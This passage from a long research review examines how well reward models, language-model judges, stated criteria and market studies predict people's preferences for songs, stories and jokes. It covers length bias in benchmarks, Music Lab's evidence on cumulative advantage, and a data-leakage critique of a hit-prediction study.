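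Wang and colleagues also compared the video models' combined ranking with YouTube views about a week after release, using old view counts they found for 64 videos by three groups. The correlations were 0.66 for Aespa, 0.41 for Twice and 0.36 for Ive, and only Aespa's stayed statistically significant after they corrected for running three tests. Views measure success rather than liking, and a video with a large budget may get both more advertising and better camerawork. The prompts also named the group, and although they included an instruction not to guess the titles, a model could still have recognised a famous video.

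The rankings of songs and their videos hardly matched, with an average correlation of 0.06. Twice's "Yes or Yes" ranked first as a song and twentieth as a video. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because a good song can have a dull video. But a company can't assume that a model's prediction for a video also applies to the song.

### Prose without the easy clues

Models that judge prose can also rely on clues that have little to do with quality, and length is among the worst. *LitBench* (2025) pairs stories from Reddit and uses readers' upvotes to decide which is better. A model trained on unfiltered pairs levelled off at about 70% accuracy, and in most cases it strongly preferred the longer story, so the researchers filtered the pairs by length. The released test has 2,480 comparisons, and *EnGRICH* (2026) runs each one in both orders to keep position from affecting the result.

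Models trained on Reddit readers' choices predicted new choices better than much larger models that were only prompted to judge. The advantage is modest in *UniCreative*'s (2026) figures for creative writing. A prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's choices 73.1% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best trained classifiers and 80.7% for *UniCreative*'s own judge, which writes a critique before choosing.

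The trained models did worse on stories newly written by language models. *LitBench* found that people disagreed with the reward model on these stories 40% of the time, only ten percentage points better than guessing. Some of that may reflect disagreement among the readers themselves, since two stories by language models may be closer in quality than two stories with very different numbers of upvotes. Still, a reward model would have to score stories like these if developers used it to train a language model to write.

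In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team and M-A-P tried to remove all the easy clues. They had 20 language models respond to creative requests in 51 genres, from poems to advertisements, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious errors. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 2 for competent but predictable writing and 3 for writing that was both creative and fit to publish. The team kept a pair of texts if at least two of its three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least a point, which left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

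Four standard reward models, which output a single score, averaged 52.7% accuracy. Fourteen prompted language models averaged 53.9%, although the best reached 68.7% in English. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning first, got 81.8% of the English pairs right. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that ordinary reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning.

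The published results support this less clearly than the averages suggest. The model that scored 81.8% in English scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models that reason before scoring got between 50.3% and 62.6%. One of those two is the same size as the top model and works in the same way, yet scored 25 points lower in English, so reasoning can't explain that difference. In the AesRM study, too, the version that wrote out its reasons beat the one that didn't by only half a point.

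Not all the ordinary reward models failed. RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% of the English pairs right, and with 1,200 pairs, guessing would almost never score more than about four points from 50%. Nvidia made another of the four, AceMath-7B, to grade mathematics, so its poor results on poetry aren't surprising. Its English scores are also identical to those of a different model nearly four times its size in seven of the eight genres. This is probably a copying error, and it affects the 52.7% average.

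*Beyond Correctness* also reports that models' scores varied greatly from genre to genre, and that scores on Chinese poetry ranged from 18.2% to 90%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that the test had only 11 pairs of poems. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily get as few as three or as many as eight right.

Length may not have been fully controlled either. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the two texts in every pair were about equally long. A judge might do better than chance by choosing whichever text was unusually long or short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reused 263 of these pairs and describes them as matched for length, so its benchmark may have the same problem.

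The results of *LitBench* (78%) and *Beyond Correctness* (53%) conflict less than they appear to. The better scores on Reddit stories came from models trained on Reddit readers' choices. The reward models in *Beyond Correctness* had not trained on the choices of its eleven annotators, who had spent eight hours learning a particular scoring guide. Ordinary reward models may be unable to recognise good writing once the errors are removed, or they may not have learned what these annotators were looking for. These reward models and the prompted judges date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models might do better.

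Training an ordinary reward model on some of the annotators' choices and testing it on the rest would help distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers could also score a rule that uses only length, as Wu and colleagues did with filenames. If that rule scored well above 50%, they would need to re-examine the 81.8% result.

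## Experiments on how much of a preference can be put into words

A model trained on readers' upvotes can predict which story they will prefer, but nobody can read how it reaches its predictions. A written list of criteria would be easier to check and correct, so it's worth knowing how much of readers' preferences the list would miss. Asking people why they like what they like is the obvious way to write one, but it can change what they like.

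### Asking people for their reasons

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their degree and career plans. All then rated the posters from 1 to 9, and each was left alone in the room to choose one to take home.

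Twenty of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. Giving reasons raised the balloon cartoon's average rating from 3.9 to 6.2 and lowered each painting's average rating by about a point.

The students asked for reasons gave about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although students who weren't asked rated those posters below the middle of the scale. For a typical student who gave reasons, the correlation between how favourable her reasons were and how she then rated the posters was 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the paintings was hard to put into words, so the students wrote down what was easy to say and then adopted the opinion it implied.

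About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned the students to ask whether they had hung the poster, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. On a scale where the average student scored about 0, those who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26. Wilson and colleagues suggest that once the reasons faded from memory, these students went back to their usual way of seeing pictures and regretted their choice.

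That isn't the whole explanation, because students who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than students who took one without giving reasons, averaging −0.10 compared with 0.23. Only six students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster answered the phone, too few to show whether they were the least satisfied. So the study is better evidence that giving reasons reduced satisfaction than of why it did.

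Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had found something similar with strawberry jam. Among 49 students, those who analysed why they liked or disliked each brand agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. In a second study of 243 students, analysing reasons also made their choices of college courses agree less with expert opinion.

JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching demonstration, treats the jam experts' ratings as an objective measure of quality. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a student who disagrees with the experts and enjoys her jam is no worse off, so they later asked the students how satisfied they were with the posters, which measures liking rather than worth. Anyone collecting preference pairs would be wise to record the choice before asking for an explanation.

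### Finding the reasons in the choices

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for reasons in choices people have already made. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, started with pairs of jokes that people had compared. A language model wrote seven to ten short notes on how the jokes in each pair differed, several thousand in all. A clustering program then grouped notes with similar meanings. Tikhonov and Ivanov dropped the small groups and merged duplicates, which left 17 named features, including clear punchline, wordplay with purpose, economy of words, exaggeration and dark humour.

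To compare two new jokes, a language model scores each feature from 0 to 1, where 1 means the feature fits joke A much better and 0 means it fits joke B much better. A regression on human choices then estimates each feature's weight.

One of their examples pairs two jokes about pi. In joke A, someone claims to know all its digits but to forget the order. In joke B, a man keeps telling a friend who is afraid of pi that it's irrational. The model scored the pair 1 on natural dialogue, which favours A, and 0 on wordplay, which favours B. Suppose an audience gives dialogue a weight of 1 and wordplay a weight of 2. Measured from the neutral score of 0.5, A gains 1 × 0.5 for dialogue and loses 2 × 0.5 for wordplay, so the total is −0.5 and B wins. An audience with the weights reversed would prefer A.

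Tikhonov and Ivanov fitted the weights separately to three sets of choices: votes on Reddit, choices by paid raters recruited through the company Scale AI, and choices on Humor Arena, a website that compares jokes written by language models. The table gives the percentage of pairs each version got right; guessing would get 50%.

| Weights learned from | Reddit | Paid raters | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
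| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid raters | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

All three versions start from the same 17 features and differ mainly in how much each feature counts. You can know that an audience cares about wordplay and brevity without knowing which joke it will choose when the longer one has the better pun. Predicting that choice requires weights, which have to come from that audience's choices even though the features can be named in advance.

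The Reddit weights were almost useless on the other two sets. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that Reddit votes also depend on when a joke appeared and how many people saw it, so the regression may have picked up patterns specific to the site as well as what its users find funny. The paid raters' weights did better on both other sets than on their own, which suggests that their 64% on their own set reflects difficult pairs or inconsistent raters more than badly chosen weights.

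As a baseline, Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model which joke was better. It agreed with people 41% of the time on Reddit, 32% on the paid raters' pairs and 37% on Humor Arena. They don't explain why it did worse than guessing. The model may have preferred the jokes that people liked less, it may have sometimes refused to choose, with each refusal counted as a mistake, or a programming error may have swapped some labels.

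If the model did answer every time, reversing its answers would give 59%, 68% and 63%, and the 68% would beat the 17-feature model on the paid raters' pairs. So this baseline can't show how much the named features help. A fairer comparison is with a version that scored each joke separately on the 17 features. That version got 63%, 58% and 45%, so looking at both jokes together clearly helped.

### Measuring what the criteria leave out

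Seventeen features might miss a lot, and an accuracy of 77% doesn't show whether a better predictor was possible. Spangher and colleagues address this by comparing three models, as described in the first section.

The *verifiable* component comes from programmed checks, such as the length of a text or whether code passes its tests. The *articulable* component is the improvement in prediction from stated criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds". In several search methods, a language model reads examples of successful and unsuccessful texts and proposes criteria that might separate them. Another language model scores every text on every criterion, and a trained model combines the scores. The *tacit* component, or gap, is any further improvement from training Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, directly on the texts and verdicts.

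The data cover 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The verdicts are real decisions, such as votes, acceptances and prizes, so most of them measure success or gatekeepers' choices rather than private enjoyment. The main results exclude *New Yorker* captions because the models couldn't see the cartoons.

A model's score is the percentage of the time it ranks a random successful text above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 50. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

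stated share = (score with criteria − 50) / (full model's score − 50)

For upvotes on Reddit jokes, that is (72.1 − 50) / (76.0 − 50), or 85%. The table gives the results for jokes and some of the fiction tasks.

| Verdict | Programs only | With stated criteria | Full model | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke upvotes, Reddit | 63.4 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 85% |
| Story upvotes, Reddit | 60.9 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 57% |
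| Followers of online serials | 61.0 | 63.2 | 69.9 | 66% |
| Wigleaf Top 50 very short stories | 57.3 | 60.5 | 59.3 | all |

Averaged by field, the stated share was at least 85% in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Spangher and colleagues found humour hard to reduce to programs but fairly easy to describe, though they had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words.

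The best criteria for jokes help explain this. One was misdirection, which a comedy teacher might mention. An even better one was "virality/shareability", which hardly explains a joke. To apply it, the language model has to guess whether people will pass the joke on, and it can do so only because it has read a great many jokes and reactions to them. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that how much can be put into words depends on who reads the words. The 85% applies to a reader that already has some sense of what people find funny, and a reader without that sense would get much less from the same criteria.

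One humour result, on jokes picked by the staff of a comedy show, is too uncertain to use. The test had only 80 winning jokes, and the paper's figures conflict. In the main results, the criteria scored 70.3 and the full model 73.2, a stated share of 88%. A separate comparison puts the most that criteria could achieve at 57.9, which would make the share 34%.

Crowds' preferences were harder to put into words than those of people selecting a few winners. Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group shares and which changes too often for anyone to write down. They also suggest that people who pick winners favour qualities they can name because they have to defend their choices.

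The Wigleaf result is weak evidence that taste can be put into words. Both the winners and the losers had already reached an expert's longlist, and no model scored much above 60. When models can predict so little, there could be no gap even if words missed part of the judges' taste.

### Removing clues that aren't about quality

A model trained on the full texts might beat the criteria by picking up clues that have nothing to do with good writing. Spangher and colleagues looked for such clues in several ways. They shuffled the words of a text to see whether a criterion still predicted the verdict, since shuffling should destroy qualities such as good pacing. They also compared texts matched on a possible clue, such as length or date, and had a language model judge whether each remaining criterion measured quality. To check the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes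 and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the tests detected this planted clue.

For stories, the researchers listed 70 suspect features, including very short paragraphs, blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. They then subtracted the part of the trained model's score that these features could predict. The model's performance fell from 79.2 to 73.7, still well above the criteria's 66.5. For jokes, the same method lowered it from 74.7 to 64.1, below the criteria. The trained model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks tested this way.

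Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten as uninformative because the subtraction can also remove real quality. If good storytellers write more dialogue, removing everything that dialogue punctuation predicts also removes some of their skill. The objection is fair, but it leaves us without good evidence that jokes have a tacit component of any size.

It also isn't obvious which features should count as suspect. The list for jokes includes resemblance to jokes already in circulation, which may be a distraction for someone studying how well a joke is constructed. But readers enjoy a joke less if they have heard it before, so the resemblance is relevant to someone predicting laughs or votes. Spangher and colleagues accept that no statistical test can decide which features are suspect.

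### Inexpressible, or not yet expressed?

A gap between the criteria and the trained model might mean some of the preference can't be put into words, or only that nobody has found the right words yet. Spangher and colleagues tried to estimate how much the missing criteria could add, with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If most animals in the latest catch belong to known species, few species are probably left to find.

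Suppose the latest search raised the score by 0.6 points, and 40% of the criteria it proposed were new. The estimated limit on further gains is the latest gain multiplied by the share of criteria that were new and divided by the share that were not, or 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.4 points. This assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first.

For story upvotes, the estimate allowed a further gain of at most 0.9 points, but the score rose by 3.8 points, from 66.5 to 70.3, when Spangher and colleagues added criteria found by other researchers' methods. The combined criteria exceeded the estimated limit in nine of 13 tasks. On average, combining the criteria and allowing for some still undiscovered reduced the unexplained share from 38% to 21%, so almost half of what had looked tacit could be put into words.

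The remaining gap was harder to close. Improving the wording of the criteria added at most five points to the score on any task, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that a perfect language-model judge would change the score by no more than about three. They had two people read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than with the criteria. The readers often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but turning their observations into criteria closed no more than 2.5 points of the gap.

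People can name a quality without being able to measure it. In one test, both models ranked 22 stories about a necromancer. The criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The trained model favoured a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Over thousands of generated stories, it gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Writing teachers use all of these words, so the preference can be described, but it is hard to say what makes one story's voice better than another's, which is close to Sibley's point about "graceful".

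Stories therefore provide the strongest evidence that part of a preference is hard to put into words. The trained model's reduced score of 73.7 is still higher than the most generous estimate for the criteria, 71.2. But this lead of 2.5 points is far smaller than the original 12.7, and it doesn't show that nobody could state the rest. No experienced editor wrote a rubric for the study, and one might have included something the searches missed.

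The size of the gap also depends on how much data the trained model gets. On story upvotes, its score was still rising by about three points with each doubling of the training examples, while the score from criteria had levelled off. With more training stories, the stated share would probably fall below 57%, even though the readers' taste would be the same.

### Rubrics compared with examples

Developers who use written criteria to reward a language model's stories or jokes care less about whether taste can be put into words than about which method currently predicts readers' preferences better. Spangher and colleagues rebuilt part of a method that Weston, Kulikov and Saha at Meta had described in September 2026 for improving a model's writing. A language model writes a rubric, a judge scores texts with it, and another model uses the mistakes to rewrite the instructions for producing the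 rubric. The original method then trains a writing model on the scores, but Spangher and colleagues left out that step and used the rubrics to predict upvotes on jokes.

Over six rounds, the rubric's average score difference between 24 popular and 24 unpopular jokes grew from 1.44 to 2.10 points out of 10. The difference didn't grow on new jokes, so the revised rubrics were no better at predicting Reddit readers' votes. Their criteria sounded sensible, asking for "earned" surprise and "emotional truth" and marking down puns and in-jokes. The students with the posters also gave reasons that sounded right but weren't the ones behind their usual preferences.

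The first rubric, with eight criteria, scored 67.8. Lists of 74 and 101 criteria scored 68.9 and 69.1, and all the lists together scored 72.1. The model trained on the jokes themselves scored 74.7. A short rubric therefore captured most of what a long one did, and training on examples gave a modest advantage for jokes and a larger one for stories. When the two kinds of model picked different stories written for the same prompt, readers' favourite was the trained model's pick about one and a half times as often as the criteria-based model's.

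Even the rubrics in this comparison relied on examples, because the researchers used past verdicts both to find the criteria and to weight them. A developer who only describes the audience has no past verdicts to use in either way, which may be partly why the personas did so much worse than fine-tuning on *New Yorker* captions.

People are most likely to be able to explain a preference in words when there are few plausible reasons for it and those are the real ones. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people can probably explain liking without misleading themselves. Knowledge of the subject may also help. Giving reasons had little effect on the satisfaction of students who had taken more art classes, though the study was too small to establish that they differed from the other students.

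Stated criteria also predict preferences better when they have to describe only one group. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities devoted to stories and books. When the criteria had the same weights for all four communities, they scored 60.6, far below the trained model's 88.9. For the books community alone, stated criteria scored 83.7. Much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was disagreement between the communities about which posts to allow.

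## Evidence from cultural markets: why hits are hard to predict

Knowing what a community likes may not be enough to predict what will become popular there, because many people also consider what others have chosen. Nobody has time to hear every new album, so a popular one seems a sensible place to start. People also like to talk with their friends about films and books they all know. A work that becomes popular early therefore attracts more people because it is already popular, an effect sociologists call *cumulative advantage*.

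*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes how professionals often fail to predict which works will be hits, even though the biggest hits sell many times more than the average work, which suggests that they are obviously better. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million making and marketing the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months.

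Economists had explained the inequality by noting that a great album costs no more than a mediocre one, so a slightly better singer can win most of the sales. That doesn't explain why the professionals missed the better work. They may be poor judges, or early luck may have decided some of the results.

### Two equal songs

Luck alone can make one song much more popular than another that is equally good. Suppose a website offers two equally good songs, A and B, and each starts with one download. Every visitor downloads one of them, and the chance of choosing a song equals its share of the downloads so far. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

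The first visitor is equally likely to choose either song. If she chooses A, it then has two of the three downloads, so the next visitor chooses A with probability 2/3. The chance that both choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both choose B is also 1/3, so the chance that they choose different songs is 1/3 too.

The same is true however many people visit. After 98 visitors there are 100 downloads, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. So in about half of all runs, one song finishes with at least three times as many downloads as the other. If each visitor chose a song by tossing a coin, a gap that wide would appear in fewer than one in a million runs.

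For someone who knew the songs were equally good, the best prediction would be 50 downloads each, and it would typically be off by about 29. Learning more about the songs wouldn't improve the prediction. But real people don't choose only by popularity, so we can't use this example to estimate how much luck matters in practice.

### The Music Lab experiment

To find out whether Harry Potter's success was luck, we would have to rerun history several times and see whether the book became a hit each time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a small-scale version of this experiment with songs on a website called Music Lab.

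The researchers offered 48 songs by 48 little-known bands, chosen from a site where bands posted their own music. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants saw the names of the bands and songs, picked a song to hear, rated it from one to five stars and decided whether to download it. They could then hear another or leave.

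Each experiment randomly assigned about 1,400 people to choose songs without information about anyone else's choices, and the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in these worlds could see how often earlier visitors to their own world, but not the others, had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so each was a repeat run from the same starting conditions.

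The experiments differed in how prominent the download counts were. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single list with the most downloaded at the top. The independent group saw the same layout, but in random order and without the counts.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, or its share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two songs, divided by twice the average share. The coefficient is 0 if all the songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads.

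In the first experiment, the Gini coefficient was 0.24 for the independent group and ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 for the independent group and ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 in the worlds. Every world was more unequal than the independent group, and every world with a sorted list was more unequal than any world with a grid.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's market share in every pair of worlds. If a song had 1% of downloads in one world and 5% in another, the difference was four percentage points. They averaged these differences over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Two groups of people will never choose exactly alike, even without any influence, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured the differences between the halves.

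A song's success varied significantly more between the worlds than between the independent halves. The sorted list raised unpredictability by about another 50%, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Salganik and colleagues used a song's market share in the independent group as their measure of its quality, though it measures how much these visitors as a group liked the song. The best-liked songs rarely did badly in the worlds, and the least-liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share was hardest to predict for the best-liked songs, because they sometimes became enormous hits and sometimes did only fairly well. Songs in the middle varied most in rank.

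### How popularity affected people's choices

The download counts mainly changed which songs people heard. In the first experiment, visitors to the worlds had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was most popular when they arrived, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. With the sorted list, the chances were nearly 50% and 5%. This strongly affected downloads because the typical visitor listened to only one song, and nobody could download a song without playing it.

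The list also makes the second experiment harder to interpret. The song with the highest count was also at the top of the page, and people may click on whatever is at the top regardless of what others think. This matters for studying conformity but less for predicting sales, since shops and streaming services also put popular works where people will see them first.

Salganik and Watts later repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people from another study, who were older and more international. Songs' success in the two new worlds was about as unequal as before, but seemed more predictable. They suspect this was because these visitors heard twice as many songs, which made it harder for a good song to go unnoticed.

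Different songs did well with the new audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds with a sorted list, but it came fifth and sixth in the new ones. The first two experiments, by contrast, had similar audiences, and songs' average ranks over eight worlds correlated at 0.93 between them. Averaging over many worlds cancels much of the luck, as averaging over many raters cancels private taste, but in a real market we see only one world.

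In *Leading the Herd Astray*, another follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because the inverted ranking led them to songs they didn't like.

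That recovery shows that cumulative advantage has limits. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a theory of how this can happen. If enough people ignore the ranking and choose the work they think is best, they make it more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. Early luck should therefore matter less when people can easily tell that one work is better than its rivals, and more when several are about equally good.

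### What knowing people's taste is worth

Salganik and Watts used the Music Lab data to estimate how well a record executive could predict a song's success after testing it on listeners. Their baseline prediction gave all 48 songs the same market share. In the worlds with a sorted list, its total error was 0.77, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Using the independent group's market shares as the prediction reduced the total error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%. With the older audience, the improvement was 38%.

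These figures probably understate what the executive could achieve. The independent group's market shares were much more equal than those in the worlds, so predictions based on them were bound to be too low for the hits and too high for the flops. An executive who knew that markets exaggerate differences in liking could spread the predictions further apart. That would reduce the error, but some would remain because the results differed from world to world.

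Results from a different audience helped even less. Using a world from the older audience to predict one from the younger audience reduced the error by 2%, and predicting in the other direction increased it by 3%. Each world's results combined its audience's taste with its own luck, and neither carried over well to the other audience. Salganik and Watts call this comparison only suggestive because they didn't design the experiment to make it. Still, it's a reason to be cautious about training a model on one country's charts to predict another's.

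Cumulative advantage may also have distorted the Reddit upvotes that researchers used to train models of jokes and stories. The average ratings in *The New Yorker*'s caption contest are a more reliable measure of how much people like a joke, since they don't rise just because more people have seen a caption.

### Attempts to predict hits

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) claims to have largely solved the problem for music. It reviews earlier attempts, most of which did badly. Models of film success did no better than a coin flip, even with information about the director, stars, budget and release date. A study that scanned 28 people's brains while they listened to 20 songs identified only 30% of the hits.

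Merritt and colleagues played 24 recent songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs and labelled 13 as hits, each with more than 700,000 plays, and 11 as flops. A commercial system converted the heart data into an "immersion" score, which is supposed to reflect attention and emotion. Its maker, Immersion Neuroscience, is listed among the authors' affiliations. The researchers averaged the scores across listeners, leaving a few numbers for each song.

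A simple statistical model using two of these numbers correctly classified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops. Calling every song a hit would have been right 54% of the time. Merritt and colleagues fitted and tested the model on the same 24 songs, so the results don't show how well it would classify new ones.

Twenty-four songs are far too few for most machine learning, so the researchers used a program to generate 10,000 synthetic observations with the same statistical patterns as the real data. They trained a more complex model on half of these and tested it on the other half, where it was right 97% of the time. It also got 23 of the 24 original songs right.

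Researchers at Princeton University called the results bogus because of *data leakage*, where information from the test data gets into the training data. Merritt and colleagues had generated the synthetic data from all 24 songs before dividing it, so both halves contained information about the same songs. There were over 400 synthetic observations for every real song, and a model could do well by finding a near-copy in the training half. K-nearest neighbours, the method that contributed almost all of the model's accuracy, classifies each case by looking up the most similar training examples. Testing on the original songs didn't solve the problem, because the training data had been generated from them.

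When the Princeton researchers corrected the mistake, accuracy was little better than random. They also showed that a model could reach 100% on the synthetic data. Merritt and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no outside songs to test the model on and that it might have overfitted. This kind of mistake, called leakage, is common. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) identifies 17 fields in which leakage has been reported, affecting 294 papers.

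Even without the leakage, the study would have tested recognition of existing hits rather than prediction. The songs had been out for up to six months, and the service already had their play counts. The researchers tried to exclude familiarity by analysing only responses to songs the listener hadn't heard before. Listeners liked these hits and flops almost equally, with average ratings of 4.49 and 4.48 out of 10. This fits the idea that success depends on more than liking, but a sample of 33 people and 24 songs is too small to show much about how the two are related in general.

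### Why a good detector still picks mostly flops

A test in which about half the songs are hits also makes prediction look easier than it is. Suppose only 0.5% of new books become hits, and a publisher has a detector that correctly identifies 80% of hits and 80% of misses. Out of 10,000 books, the detector would flag 40 of the 50 hits, but also 1,990 of the 9,950 misses. Only about 2% of the 2,030 flagged books would be hits.

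The table shows the percentage of flagged works that would be hits in three markets. One market has the same share of hits as the 24 songs. In another, 4% of works are hits, because Merritt and colleagues cite research suggesting that fewer than 4% of new songs become hits.

| Share of works that are hits | Detector right 80% of the time | Detector right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (13 of 24 songs) | 83% | 97% |
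| 4% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 14% |

The publisher's detector does help. If the publisher picked 2,030 books at random, it could expect about ten hits, whereas the 2,030 books the detector picks include 40. That improvement might be worth a lot to a company that can publish thousands of books cheaply. It is much less useful to a company that can afford to promote only five, which would probably get no hits even with the detector.

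Overall accuracy can be misleading here too, because a program that labels every book a miss would be correct for 99.5% of them and never find a hit. Anyone who claims to predict hits should report how many of the flagged works succeeded, in a market with a realistic share of hits.

### Limits of the market and limits of the models

Poor predictions could mean that researchers need better models and data, or that nobody could do much better because the market itself is partly random. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked how much of the variation in success would remain if we knew everything relevant about a work in advance:

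best possible R² = 1 − (variance in success among works of the same quality) / (total variance in success)

R² is the share of the variance that a prediction explains. "Quality" here covers every stable advantage, including how well a work suits its audience. If works of the same quality always did equally well, the best possible R² would be 1. For the two songs of equal quality in the urn example, it is 0, because all the variation in their success comes from luck.

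Martin and colleagues then tried to predict how often people would retweet links on Twitter. Their data covered 852 million tweets by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Information about the content, such as its topic and the website it came from, explained less than 5% of the variance, even combined with the link's past success. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the user's past success raised this to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete information. The user's past success alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the information together.

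Adding more information barely improved on one simple measure. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variance is luck, but the extra information may have been the wrong kind. Their models used a link's general topic, with no measure of whether an article was funny or a photograph was striking. A current language model could also use the article's text, which might improve predictions. But a link's past record should already reflect some of its appeal, and including it hardly helped.

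They also simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users, where they could repeat the same post 1,000 times to see how much its spread varied. Each post had a sharing rate, the average number of people each sharer passed it on to. When every post had the same rate, a forecaster who knew the rate and who had posted first could explain about 93% of the variance in how widely posts spread. When the rate averaged 0.2 and varied between posts by 15%, knowing both for each post explained only 60%. This is probably because more contagious posts occasionally spread very widely, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

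A forecaster with imperfect knowledge did worse. In a simulation with an average of 0.3, increasing the error in estimates of contagiousness from 20% to 30% reduced the explained variance from 80% to below 60%. Small errors in estimating how much people will like something can therefore cause large errors in predicting its success.

The simulated limit of 60% is close to the 48% achieved on Twitter, which suggests that better models would have had limited room to improve. But the limit depends on how much posts vary in contagiousness, and would be higher if they varied less. The simulation also left out features of real networks, such as the tendency of friends to have similar interests. In addition, R² is sensitive to a few enormous successes, so a model might rank ordinary posts quite well and still get a low score.

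Studies that report much better results often use data on how a post is already doing. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) reports over 90% accuracy in predicting, from a post's early spread, whether it would reach a certain size. The urn shows why this is easier. If the songs stand at 15 and 5 after 18 visitors, a prediction that the leader will get 75 of the first 100 downloads will typically be off by about eight, compared with 29 for a prediction made at the start. Film studios can similarly learn a lot from the opening weekend, but as Martin and colleagues point out, that doesn't help them learn how to make a successful film.

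Music Lab provides the better evidence that some of the limit comes from the market, because the same songs had different levels of success with similar audiences. It doesn't show how large that limit is elsewhere. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, with their advertisements, critics and media attention. They may be right, but stronger influence doesn't always make success less predictable. If a studio plans to advertise one film everywhere and another hardly at all, a forecaster who knows the budgets can take that into account. People also have months to discover a good album, whereas most Music Lab visitors heard one song and left.

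A streaming service could measure the limit on predicting hits by splitting users into groups and showing each group only its own play counts for the same new songs. Without such an experiment, researchers could learn from a better model that earlier ones had missed something, but they couldn't conclude from a model's failure that better predictions were impossible.

Even though luck affects sales, a model can still learn from sales data which kinds of songs tend to do well, provided good and bad luck are spread evenly over thousands of songs. It will often be wrong about a particular song. A publisher can use predictions like these to choose several promising books to release, then use early sales to decide which ones to advertise. But advertising the early leaders also makes them sell more, so some books will become hits because they were lucky in their first week.

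## Experiments that optimise work for a learned judge

A developer can use a language model to generate fifty jokes in a minute and keep the one that a learned judge scores highest. This is called *best-of-n selection*, where n is the number of candidates. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that it writes high-scoring jokes more often.

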